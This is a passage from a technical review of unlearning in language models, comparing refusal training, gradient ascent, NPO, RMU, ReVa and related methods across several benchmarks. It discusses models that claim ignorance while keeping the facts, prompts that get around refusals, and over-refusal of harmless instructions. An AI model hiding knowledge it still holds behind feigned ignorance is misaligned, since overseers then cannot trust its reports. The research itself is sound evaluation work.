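| No replacement, gradient ascent | 75.0 | 85.1 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| No replacement, NPO | 71.3 | 84.4 | 46.9 | 61.5 |
| Reinforced model only | 96.8 | 80.7 | 50.6 | 53.4 |

Judged by replies alone, refusal training seems as effective as PerMU, and slightly more effective on rephrased questions. But after refusal training, the correct answer to a rephrased question still had an average probability of 65%, about twice PerMU's figure. This measure favours PerMU, which trains directly on the probabilities of the answer's words, while the refusal loss does not include them. UGBench calls the refusal method "DPO", but its formula is ordinary cross-entropy on "I do not know" answers. PerMU's advantage carries over to new wordings, though it leaves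 the correct answer more than twice as probable as in a model never trained on the authors.

The tables from Wang and colleagues suggest that many existing methods failed on rephrased questions because they had caused little forgetting even on the trained ones, whereas Wang and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to generalize. Every model in the table scored lower on the rephrased questions than on the trained ones. The same is true of their 50 Harry Potter questions with Llama 2 7B, where the 13 earlier methods still reproduced 87% to 100% of the correct answer on the questions used in training. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the learning rates so that each method kept a similar amount of other knowledge, which may have left most of them too weak. PerMU scored 70 on the trained Harry Potter questions and 67 on the rephrased ones, compared with about 44 and 41 for a model that had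 never seen the answers.

These results are weak evidence against the original Harry Potter method, because neither comparison tested the full method. The version in UGBench keeps the reinforced model but sets $\alpha$ to 1 and drops the anchor terms, which leaves only the ingredient that Eldan and Russinovich found ineffective by itself. The version Liu and colleagues tested changes the names but leaves out the reinforced model.

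The harder question forms changed the ranking. The next table shows how much the Phi model's answers overlapped with the correct answers on facts from ZsRE, a set of simple factual questions. "Instruction only" means the researchers told the model to act as if it had forgotten the subject, without any unlearning training.

| Method | Reversed question | Another name for the subject | One-hop question |
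|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 50.4 | 50.4 | 49.1 |
| PerMU | 74.0 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Refusals with a retain term | 81.8 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 86.7 | 92.4 | 99.3 |
| Instruction only | 87.2 | 64.8 | 81.7 |

PerMU forgot more than the refusal and NPO models in all three forms, but it was still far from matching the model that was never trained on the facts. A plain instruction worked better than PerMU when the question used another name for the subject, and slightly better on one-hop questions, but it also lost some of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. A model given an instruction can use its knowledge that two names refer to one person, whereas adding noise to one name during training may not affect the other.

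PerMU's lead on one-hop questions also disappeared with a different model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it scored 73.8, compared with 72.3 for refusals and 74.2 for NPO, both with a retain term. The same three models scored between 56 and 59 on the questions used for unlearning, so each revealed considerably more when a question required using the fact as a step towards another answer.

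## Refusals about real people, asked in four forms

When Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues changed the wording or language of a question, refusal training held up fairly well, judging by the model's replies. But their test items were still questions, as in refusal training. An incomplete sentence or a list of options looks quite different. Ye and colleagues built the ORT benchmark to measure how much these differences in format matter.

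### The benchmark and the four methods

ORT covers 200 well-known people, with questions in four forms: direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and spelled-out answers. Real people make a harder test than TOFU's invented authors. A model learns about those authors from a small set of question-answer pairs shortly before the experiment. Its training text covers celebrities in many kinds of writing, so it can probably retrieve a fact such as Stephen King's birth year in many ways.

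The benchmark measures the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it can detect changes that don't show in the reply. For example, if the probability of "1947" fell from 90% to 55% (invented figures), the model would still usually say "1947", even though unlearning had had an effect.

Ye and colleagues tested four common methods, which fall into two pairs:

| Method | Training data | What the model learns to produce |
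|---|---|---|
| Refusal training ("rejection tuning") | Question-answer pairs | A refusal |
| DPO | Question-answer pairs | A refusal, in preference to the true answer |
| Gradient ascent | Running text | Nothing specified |
| NPO | Running text | Nothing specified |

They trained with LoRA, set a separate learning rate for each method and averaged the results over 100 of the people.

### Results by question form

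The next table shows how far two of the methods lowered the probability of the correct answer on Llama 3 8B, as a percentage of its original value. All the questions are about people the model was supposed to forget.

| Question form | Refusal training | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58.12% | 42.47% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 34.03% | 48.95% |
| Multiple choice | 5.67% | 20.03% |
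| Spelled-out answer | 19.23% | 14.62% |

Refusal training has its largest effect on direct questions, the form used in training, and almost no effect on multiple choice. Its largest reduction is about ten times its smallest. Gradient ascent, which used running text for training, has its largest effect on fill-in-the-blank sentences, the form most like running text. Its effect varies less, with the largest reduction a little over three times the smallest.

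Ye and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In the first, forgetting doesn't transfer from one task to another, as when a model refuses to answer a question but completes the matching sentence. In the second, the test requires tokens that did not appear in training, such as the letter A or single digits.

The second explanation fits gradient ascent well. Gradient ascent trains directly against the words of the true answer, and its effect is much weaker on the two forms that replace those words with other tokens. The explanation fits refusal training less well, because refusal training's loss includes neither "1947" nor the letter A. The difference between 58% and 6% must therefore come mainly from how the model reacts to the prompt. A question that asks for the answer to be spelled out still looks much like an ordinary question, which may be why refusal training affects that form more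 than it affects multiple choice.

### If the model only learned to refuse

A simple calculation, which is not from Ye and colleagues, shows what these figures would mean if refusal training left the knowledge completely intact. Suppose the unlearned model refuses with probability $r$ and otherwise answers exactly as it did before. Then:

$$P(\text{answer}) = (1-r)\,P_0$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability of the correct answer before unlearning. The percentage reduction is then $r$. The model would refuse about 58% of the time on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, 19% on spelled-out answers and 6% on multiple choice.

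For people the model was supposed to remember, refusal training lowered the probability of the correct answer to direct questions by about 48%, so $r$ is about 0.48. Switching from a person the model should forget to one it should remember therefore lowers $r$ by only 0.10, while switching from a direct question to multiple choice lowers it by 0.52. This suggests that the refusal depends much more on the form of the question than on the person.

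It is also possible to estimate how much the person's identity adds. Suppose the form of a direct question triggers a refusal 48% of the time, whoever the question is about, and a forgotten person's name acts as a second, independent trigger with probability $q$. The model answers only if neither trigger fires:

$$1 - 0.58 = (1-0.48)(1-q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.19$, so the name would prevent only about a fifth of the answers that the form had not already prevented. The estimate relies on a strong assumption of independence, so it is only a rough measure of how poorly the refusals target the right people.

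None of this proves that the knowledge is intact. The formula can turn any reduction into a value of $r$, including the 42% from gradient ascent, which taught no refusals. A better test would compare the probability of "1947" with that of wrong years such as "1952". If unlearning only adds refusals, it lowers the probability of every substantive answer by the same factor, so the ratio between them should not change. If the fact has weakened, the probability of "1947" should fall relative to the other years. TOFU's truth ratio measures something close to this.

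The multiple-choice result is stronger evidence, but it needs adjusting for guessing. A model that had completely forgotten the fact would still give the correct one of four options a probability of about 25%. If the original model gave it 90%, another invented figure, complete forgetting would lower that probability by only 72%. Refusal training's reduction of 5.67% would take it from 90% to about 85%, which is 8% of the way to 25%. Gradient ascent's reduction of 20.03% would take it 28% of the way. Both methods therefore look slightly more effective after allowing for guessing, but the fact is still easy to retrieve after refusal training.

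*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of 12 unlearning methods, warns that models that behave very differently after unlearning can get the same multiple-choice result. This is a serious problem when accuracy falls, because the model may have lost the fact or training may have damaged its ability to answer anything. It is less of a problem when accuracy stays high, because a model that keeps choosing the right year from several plausible ones must still have some access to the fact.

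A newer refusal method shows a similar split on hazardous knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method reduced the success rate of hazardous open-ended requests by 91.4% on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing open-ended requests and leaves the underlying facts in place. Someone who had narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the model to choose between them. On Granite-4.2-3B, multiple-choice accuracy fell substantially, but so did accuracy on a general knowledge test.

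### The earlier evidence from RWKU

Jin and colleagues found a similar imbalance between direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences a year before ORT. To make their refusal data, they had the model write questions about each person and replaced its answers with lines from TOFU's list of refusals. Three of the six published examples about King are about the fictional Maine town where he sets many of his stories. The test questions range more widely, from his pseudonym to the school he attended before high school. The refusals therefore seem to have spread to facts that the training questions did not cover. A trigger-response pattern would easily produce this, because a new question about King would only have to resemble the old ones to trigger a refusal.

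The DPO runs used invented biographies instead. Jin and colleagues told the original model that it did not know the person at all and asked it to make up a short biography, which became the preferred text. The rejected text was a biography the model wrote when told that it knew the person very well.

The table below converts Jin and colleagues' Llama 3 results into percentage reductions to make them easier to compare with ORT's. Jin and colleagues did not calculate these percentages themselves. Their scores measure overlap with the correct answer, while ORT's measure probability. The first four rows are from runs that could change all the model's weights. In the last row, the researchers only instructed the model to answer as if it had never known the person.

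| Method | Forgotten, fill-in-the-blank | Forgotten, direct question | Forgotten, harder prompts | Neighbouring, fill-in-the-blank | Neighbouring, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 15% | 82% | 71% | 9% | 47% |
| False biographies, DPO | 46% | 50% | 46% | 38% | 40% |
| NPO | 61% | 73% | 68% | 21% | 18% |
| Gradient ascent | 54% | 59% | 40% | 12% | 14% |
| Instruction only | 69% | 98% | 87% | 32% | 45% |

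The refusal formula suits these scores well because a plain refusal has almost no overlap with the correct answer. It gives estimated refusal rates of about 82% for direct questions about the forgotten person and 47% for direct questions about neighbouring facts. The second rate is close to ORT's 48% for people the model should remember, but the same two-trigger calculation puts the added effect of the person at about 0.67, compared with 0.19 in ORT. RWKU's refusals were therefore considerably more selective. The difference may come from the training or from the test sets, since RWKU's neighbouring facts concern things related to the forgotten person, while ORT's retained facts concern other people.

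The prompts help narrow down what triggers the refusals. Jin and colleagues asked the model to "briefly answer the following question" for direct questions and to "complete the blank in the following question" for incomplete sentences. Both prompts then printed the word "Question", the test item and the word "Answer". The model refused far more often for direct questions, so neither the layout nor the word "Question" can be the main trigger. The trigger is more likely to be the request to answer, the interrogative sentence, or both.

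The gap may also arise because the fill-in-the-blank items come from sentences in Wikipedia articles and often include helpful context. One about the investor Warren Buffett gives his full name, the day and month of his birth and his birthplace, and leaves out only the year. The direct questions ask for various facts in new words. The original model scored 86 on the blanks and 76 on the questions, so the blanks were somewhat easier even before unlearning. That difference is too small to explain reductions of 15% and 82%, but RWKU does vary more than the form of the question.

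In the published version of their paper, Jin and colleagues added a manual check of 1,000 sampled items and found 99.1% of them accurate, so wrong reference answers are unlikely to explain the gap. However, they ran every experiment with one fixed random seed, which makes it hard to say how much the smaller differences in the table would vary between runs.

Individual replies show that the refusals were uneven. The refusal-trained model filled in "Pittsburgh" when given a sentence about the businessman Mark Cuban with his birthplace missing. When asked which university he transferred to, it said it did not have the answer, even though the prompt included an example question about him with its answer. Yet it replied "Shark Tank" when asked directly which reality show he was known for. The DPO model, which had trained on false biographies, also gave Cuban's birthplace correctly, but it put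 Buffett's birth in 1920 instead of 1930. We would expect that kind of error if training had taught the model a new ending for a familiar sentence, though a few selected examples can't establish how often it happened.

### Other signs that the knowledge remained

Jin and colleagues also measured how predictable real text about the forgotten people was to each model. Researchers use such tests, called membership inference attacks, to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. A higher score means the text is less predictable, which suggests the model retains less of it. The score fell from 226.7 for the original model to 222.7 after refusal training, so the text became slightly more predictable. From the same starting point, it rose to 243.6 after DPO, 258.6 after gradient ascent and 278.9 after NPO.

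This result fits the view that refusal training leaves knowledge in place, but the test is lenient for the other methods. They trained the model on biographies of these people and, as expected, changed the predictability of similar text. The measure may also miss forgetting, because most words in a biography don't depend on facts about its subject. For example, gradient ascent with LoRA lowered the score on direct questions by 30% but left predictability almost unchanged, at 224.1.

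Refusal training did best of the trained methods on the harder prompts, which suggests that the trigger for refusals was less narrow than it seemed. One prompt asked for the stage name of the rapper Curtis James Jackson III, then added that the accurate response was about to follow. Added words like these try to prevent a refusal by starting the answer for the model, but the refusal-trained model still said that it could not answer. Its refusals were therefore not limited to prompts that end with a question mark. It did not always refuse, however, and named Alanis Morissette when a user who claimed to admire the lyrics of "You Oughta Know" asked who the artist was.

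The refusals also did not spread to all questions. After refusal training, the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, rose from 53.5 to 59.3. The trivia prompts contained several worked examples, which may have encouraged the model to answer, and the questions were unrelated to the forgotten person. Either difference could explain why the model answered trivia but declined so many questions about neighbouring facts. Training on false biographies instead cut the trivia score to 25.8. Jin and colleagues think that rewarding the model for making things up about one person encouraged it to make things up more generally.

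Over-refusal also depended on how Jin and colleagues trained the model. When they made it forget between 10 and 50 people at once, refusal training was more stable than the other methods and did little damage to neighbouring facts. DPO and NPO could not remove knowledge of the people without removing other knowledge too, and gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people. These runs used lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data than the single-person runs. The heavy over-refusal in the table may therefore come partly from training too hard on a small set of questions about one person.

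The instruction-only results show that a refusal can extend to incomplete sentences. The instructed model often replied that it was not familiar with the information, including when it had to fill in Cuban's birthplace. Its score on the blanks fell by 69%, compared with 15% after refusal training, so the wording of the refusal does not explain why refusal training had less effect on blanks. An instruction to know nothing about Cuban covers blanks as well as questions, whereas training examples that contain only questions don't show the model how to treat blanks.

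The instruction reduced performance on neighbouring facts about as much as refusal training did when the questions were direct, and more when they were fill-in-the-blank. On Phi-3 Mini, it lowered the score on direct questions only from 47.4 to 34.6 and had almost no effect on fill-in-the-blank questions. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who controls the prompt can remove it.

### Target or training format?

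ORT's comparisons can't separate the effect of a refusal target from the effect of the training format. Both methods with a refusal target used question-answer pairs for training, while both methods without a replacement answer used running text. Comparing the two methods within either group shows the effect of the loss, but comparing across groups changes both the target and the format. Gradient ascent's advantage on fill-in-the-blank questions could therefore come entirely from training on sentences, so the results don't establish that refusals generalize poorly or that developers should choose another target.

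Results from methods that use no refusals make the format a serious candidate explanation. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested two such methods, RMU and SimNPO (a variant of NPO), on facts about 20 authors. The training questions were in Hindi, written in either the native script or the Latin alphabet, and the tests used both. The answers were always in the native script. Both methods suppressed the answer much more when the training and test questions used the same script. Matching the scripts raised the negative logarithm of the answer's probability by an additional 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, where each unit divides the probability by about 2.7.

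*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) also found uneven forgetting, but the order of the forms differs from ORT's. Models forgot more on true-or-false items and on items that ask whether a reason explains a claim, and less on multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. For every method in the study, errors dropped sharply when the questions used in unlearning were reworded. Multiple choice resists unlearning in both benchmarks, but the forms have no fixed ranking, so a researcher cannot predict a method's result on one form from its result on another.

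RWKU partly avoids this problem. Its DPO and NPO runs both trained against the model's own true biographies, and DPO added the false biographies as a preferred alternative, so comparing them roughly shows what a replacement adds when the training format stays the same. The false biographies did not make forgetting broader. DPO lowered scores on forgotten facts less than NPO did in all three forms, and it did about twice as much damage to neighbouring facts. Gradient ascent on the same kind of text also affected fill-in-the-blank items and questions fairly evenly, which also suggests that the even effect comes more from the running text than from the alternative answers. The evidence is limited because Jin and colleagues chose each method's learning rate separately, and the DPO and NPO losses differ in more than the added text.

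Even the choice of running text can matter. Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on biographies the model had written and, separately, on Wikipedia text. Forgetting was similar in both cases, but the score on fill-in-the-blank questions about neighbouring facts fell from 95.6 to 84.6 with the model's own text and to 68.6 with Wikipedia's. They suggest that the Wikipedia text contains more irrelevant material, which the model also unlearns. The Wikipedia runs also made four passes over the data instead of three, so some of the extra damage may come from longer training.

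A cleaner experiment would keep ORT's question-answer pairs and loss but replace the refusals with false answers such as "1952". If the model then forgot the facts when tested with blanks and multiple-choice items as well as direct questions, the choice of replacement answer would explain the difference. Researchers could also run gradient ascent on the question-answer pairs. If gradient ascent then lost its advantage on blanks, the training format would be the better explanation. The remaining combination, refusals in running text, is harder to arrange, because a model shouldn't learn to write sentences like "Stephen King was born in I don't know". Ye and colleagues' own method, ROCR, avoids the choice of training format by editing the weights directly.

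## "I don't know" answers that leave the knowledge in place

In both ORT and RWKU, refusal training made models decline many questions that they should have answered. Yuan and colleagues designed IDK+AP to prevent this. It combines the usual training on "I don't know" answers (IDK) with answer preservation (AP), an extra loss on the retain set. The trained model still answers most retained questions instead of refusing them. However, neither part of the loss includes the answers to be forgotten, and tests in other question forms suggest that the model still knows them.

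### Keeping refusals off retained questions

Yuan and colleagues found that refusals spread to retained questions even with the ordinary retain term, which trains the model on correct answers to those questions. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse questions about 10 of TOFU's 200 authors, with a retain term for the others. The model still gave the words of correct answers about the other authors an average probability of 0.74, but it refused almost every question, and its replies had an overlap of only 0.01 with those answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

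Both figures can be true because the probability is an average over the words of the correct answer, and the model predicts each word after seeing the correct words before it. One TOFU question is how many novels the invented author Yevgeny Grimkov has published. Given the words "Yevgeny Grimkov has published", the model may still assign "nine" a high probability, but a user never sees this if the reply begins with "I'm not sure". Whether the model answers or refuses depends largely on the opening word, which contributes only a small part of the loss on a long answer. This may be why the ordinary retain term protects so little.

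The AP loss compares the correct answer directly with a refusal:

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a question from the retain set, $y$ is its correct answer and $y'$ is a refusal drawn at random from TOFU's list. Minimizing this loss makes the correct answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Researchers average it over the retain set and add it to the cross-entropy loss that trains the model to refuse questions from the forget set. The formula resembles DPO but doesn't require a frozen copy of the model.

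The strength of this push depends on how close the refusal is to winning:

$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_\theta(y'\mid x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the correct answer is 500 million times as probable as the refusal, $W$ is about 0.12. Ratios this large are possible because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. $W$ rises to 0.5 when the two are equally probable and to 0.88 when the refusal is 500 million times as probable as the correct answer. The loss therefore has little effect at first and a stronger effect as refusals become more probable.

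The next table shows results after unlearning 20 of TOFU's authors. "Maximum entropy", another method from the same paper, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability.

| Training | Retained, overlap | Retained, probability | Forgotten, overlap | Forgotten, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, ordinary retain term | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Refusals, AP loss | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
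| NPO, ordinary retain term | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Maximum entropy, ordinary retain term | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The two refusal runs differ only in the retain term, so the AP loss explains the rise in retained overlap from 0.14 to 0.71. Training on refusals therefore doesn't have to cause over-refusal. But the words of the forgotten answers still have an average probability of 0.70. Some of this doesn't depend on the facts, since TOFU's answers often repeat words from the question. Even so, NPO and maximum entropy lowered this probability much further, though maximum entropy left the model replying to forgotten questions with strings of random characters.

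How much the model forgets depends on the training loss as well as the replacement answer. When Yuan and colleagues taught the same refusals with DPO and kept the AP loss, a combined forgetting score fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

They also tested unlearning of real people on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 20 people to forget, 20 in the retain set and 20 others for testing. Plain refusal training cut the overlap on questions about the test group from 0.78 to 0.002, while IDK+AP cut it only to 0.71, so the AP loss preserved answers about people who never appeared in training. IDK+AP lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.39 to 0.23 for the forgotten people and from 0.34 to 0.30 for the test group. It may therefore have weakened some facts about the forgotten people as well as hiding them.

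The protection weakens on questions unlike those in the retain set. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 51% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to TriviaQA's short questions and answers, which are similar in format to the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO reduced TriviaQA accuracy even more, so refusals are not the only cause. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues unlearned TOFU's fictional authors in nine successive rounds of 20. By the end, few authors remained in the retain set, and the model performed badly on general knowledge. Adding unrelated instructions and responses to the shrinking retain set prevented much of this damage.

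### Measuring whether a refusal lasts

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) devised measures to distinguish real ignorance from hidden knowledge and applied them to nine unlearning methods. They used WMDP's biology questions and rewrote about 1,200 of them as open-ended questions.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Open questions to which the model refuses or states uncertainty |
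| Rejection rate after a second asking | Open questions on which the model refuses and then stands by its refusal |
| "I don't know" choices | Multiple-choice questions on which the model picks "I don't know", added as a fifth option |
| Irrelevant choices | The same, but with "I like the weather in California" as the fifth option |

A program detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm not confident" and words such as "sorry". Gu and colleagues checked the program against GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 replies. About 88% of the replies the program flagged were refusals, and it found about 91% of all refusals.

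The second prompt asks whether the model is really sure that it doesn't know, yes or no, rather than repeating the original question. "Yes" or a further refusal counts as standing by the first reply, while "no" or "not sure" counts as backing down. A model can therefore back down without revealing any knowledge. The reply "no" is also ambiguous, because it could mean "no, I don't know".

The irrelevant sentence shows whether a model picks "I don't know" for its meaning or for its position. In one experiment, a model unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" on 71.01% of questions and the sentence about the weather on 71.12%. It had learned to avoid the four real options, whatever the fifth one was. When Gu and colleagues placed the extra option at random among the five positions, the model chose both sentences at rates below the 20% expected from guessing.

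### High accuracy behind the refusals

The table below shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, labeled Llama 3 in the paper's caption but Qwen3 in its text. The figures for the second asking are the published rejection rate multiplied by the share of refusals that remained after the follow-up. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Rejection rate | After a second asking | "I don't know" choices | Irrelevant choices |
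|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.09% | 5.92% | 5.6% | 12.14% | 2.36% |
| IDK+AP | 70.70% | 15.01% | 5.3% | 9.77% | 1.86% |
| NPO | 27.65% | 0.21% | 0.0% | 71.01% | 71.12% |

IDK+AP more than doubled the rejection rate but lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so the model could still tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The extra refusals also disappeared at the follow-up, where the IDK+AP model refused about as often as the original model. They did not carry over to multiple choice either, where the IDK+AP model picked the "I don't know" option slightly less often than the original model did, even though that option was close in meaning to the responses it had been trained to give.

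After IDK+AP training, Zephyr 7B, another open-weight model, refused relatively often in both rounds and still kept high accuracy. Its refusals were fairly stable, so the objection to refusal training on this model is that it left the knowledge in place.

These results are harder to interpret because of how the models were trained. Gu and colleagues used ten refusal sentences, and the examples they give decline to discuss the subject without claiming ignorance. A model trained to decline a topic would be telling the truth if it then said it knew the answer. They also describe their IDK+AP runs as ordinary supervised training with LoRA and don't mention the AP loss, so they may have tested something closer to plain refusal training. Omitting the AP loss would matter less for multiple-choice accuracy, because that loss acts only on retained questions.

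### Does the model learn only a phrase?

Gu and colleagues argue that refusal training builds a "superficial lexical mapping" from certain trigger patterns to the words "I don't know", and that the refusals often fail when a question is reworded. This is the trigger-response hypothesis. They cite preliminary experiments for the finding but publish no figures from them.

Their main results support part of the claim, since the high multiple-choice accuracy shows that the refusals did not depend on losing the knowledge. Gu and colleagues also tested sensitivity to surface features. They changed the layout of multiple-choice questions, for example by replacing the letters A to E with lowercase letters or the names of Greek letters, and measured how much the rate of "I don't know" choices varied between layouts. The standard deviation was 1.12 percentage points for the original Zephyr model, 12.13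 after RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations, and 22.67 after RMU followed by refusal training. Refusal training thus made the choice of "I don't know" more dependent on layout, although RMU had already made it unstable.

None of these measures shows how often a model refuses a reworded question. The published evidence supports the hypothesis less well for changes of wording than for changes of format, since models still refused translated questions in the tests by Liu and colleagues and many disguised prompts in RWKU.

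### Erasing first and teaching refusal second

If refusals are misleading because the knowledge remains, a developer could first remove the knowledge and then teach the model to refuse. RMU does the first step well, lowering accuracy on WMDP towards chance while largely preserving general ability. But the RMU model refused only 1.36% of open questions, less often than the original model did, and it often made up answers. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew because of heart risks, it invented a description.

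Gu and colleagues tried two ways of adding refusals to the erased model. RMU+IDK trains it on refusal sentences, while ReVa (Refusal-Vector Alignment) trains its internal activations. They also applied ReVa after BLUR, a version of RMU with an extra training procedure to protect retained knowledge. These results are for open questions on Zephyr.

| Model | Rejection rate | After a second asking | Share of refusals that lasted |
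|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| RMU+IDK | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU+ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

Models trained with the three combined methods refuse at similar rates when first asked, but the RMU+IDK model later abandons more than half of its refusals. RMU had already removed much of the knowledge, so facts the model still holds can't easily explain this. The model had learned to start a conversation about the subject with a refusal, but it wasn't trained on what to say next.

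ReVa starts by computing a refusal direction $r$ for each layer of the erased model, using its activations when it is about to reply that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues wrote 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith born in Springfield, and instructed the model to admit when it didn't know the answer. They recorded each layer's activations just before the reply began and averaged them over the 20 questions, which gave a list of 4,096 numbers per layer.

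Training then pushes the activations on forget-set text towards this direction:

$$L_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t}\left\lVert M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x) - c\,r\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for token $t$ of the text $x$, which has $L(x)$ tokens, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. RMU uses the same formula with a random vector in place of $r$. A retain term keeps the activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values. The loss contains no refusal words. Layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 gave the best results, and training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP.

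RMU+IDK and RMU+ReVa differ in more than their targets. RMU+IDK was trained on questions and RMU+ReVa on biology documents, so RMU+ReVa's refusals may last longer because they are not tied to the question format. ReVa's direction also came from admissions of ignorance, which match the wording of the follow-up, whereas the refusal sentences declined to discuss the topic.

ReVa's refusals also have limits. Over five rounds of reworded follow-ups, the rejection rate fell steadily from 64% to 25%. In multiple-choice questions, the RMU+ReVa model picked "I don't know" only 3% or 7% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two tables is correct. Its accuracy was 30.56%, down from 64.70% for the original model and not far above chance. The loss of knowledge therefore carried over to multiple choice, but the model mostly guessed instead of admitting ignorance.

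### Steering towards refusal without erasing first

Gu and colleagues conclude that ReVa works only after a method such as RMU, because refusal training alone would be superficial. But when they applied ReVa to the original Zephyr model, accuracy stayed at 64.73% and the rejection rate was 2.43%. These figures show that the training had almost no effect, rather than that it produced a superficial refusal.

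A similar method had a strong effect without any earlier erasure. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets the target by adding a chosen vector to the original activation on each piece of forget-set text. It compares a random vector with a refusal direction, found by training a simple classifier to separate the activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. The refusal rates in the table are for harmless instructions.

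| Model and vector | WMDP accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) | Refusals of harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 58.7 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, random vector | 34.0 | 62.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal direction | 31.8 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, random vector | 26.0 | 54.9 | 9.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, refusal direction | 26.7 | 51.7 | 37.5 |

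This experiment varied little besides the target. The random vector and the refusal direction lowered WMDP accuracy by similar amounts, so pointing the activations towards refusal added little forgetting. But it did affect the model's responses, even to instructions unrelated to the forget set. Llama 3 refused every harmless instruction in the test, yet its MMLU score barely changed, so a multiple-choice test like MMLU would not detect this damage.

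ReVa did not cause such general over-refusal in Gu and colleagues' tests. After RMU and ReVa, the model answered 1,592 general questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original. The methods use different vectors, layers and strengths, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Dang and colleagues concede that their method may only block access to the knowledge and leave it in the weights.

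### Refusing when the model's scores are low

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, join erasure and refusal in another way. They train the model to have low scores for every possible word when it is asked about forgotten material, and a separate check replaces the reply with a refusal. The check uses a quantity called free energy:

$$E = -T\log\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the temperature $T$ is a constant. In an invented vocabulary of three words with $T = 1$, logits of 10, 2 and 1 put one word clearly ahead and give an energy of −10.0. Logits of 2, 2 and 1 leave no word clearly ahead and give an energy of −2.9. Yang and colleagues therefore treat low energy as a sign that the model has an answer.

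Training penalizes energy below one limit on forgotten answers and above another on retained answers, and adds ordinary cross-entropy on the retained answers. The half of the vocabulary to which the original model gives lower probability sets the limit for forgotten text, and the other half sets the limit for retained text. When the trained model replies to a user, the check averages the highest energies in the reply. If the average is above the midpoint of the two limits, the user sees a refusal from a fixed list.

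The refusal depends on the scores behind the reply, so a question can trigger it without sharing surface features with the training questions. However, the refusal is not in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the check will see the original reply. Protection then depends on how much the training erased.

Higher energy does not prove that the model has forgotten a fact. Subtracting 8 from each logit in the first example gives 2, −6 and −7, which raises the energy from −10.0 to −2.0. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. In principle, a model could pass the energy test and still prefer the correct answer as strongly as before.

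The results suggest this did not happen. On WMDP, biology accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, close to chance, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B and 20 of TOFU's authors, the check correctly identified 100% of the test questions, even when Yang and colleagues added prompts meant to bypass it. An existing filter that leaves the model unchanged scored 96.8% without those prompts and 95.6% with them.

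The results include rephrasing only as part of a combined erasing score, which is the harmonic mean of four measures, one of them the probability of paraphrased content. A harmonic mean is high only when all its parts are high, so a high score rules out a low paraphrase part. The method scored 9.55 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7.34 for the best of the other methods. If each part runs from 0 to 10, as the scores suggest, the paraphrase part must be at least 8.4. If that part is also one minus the probability, scaled to 10, the paraphrased answers had a probability of at most 16% after unlearning. This suggests that the forgetting extends beyond the original wording, but it doesn't show how changing the form of the question affects the method.

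### Is a refusal more honest than a false answer?

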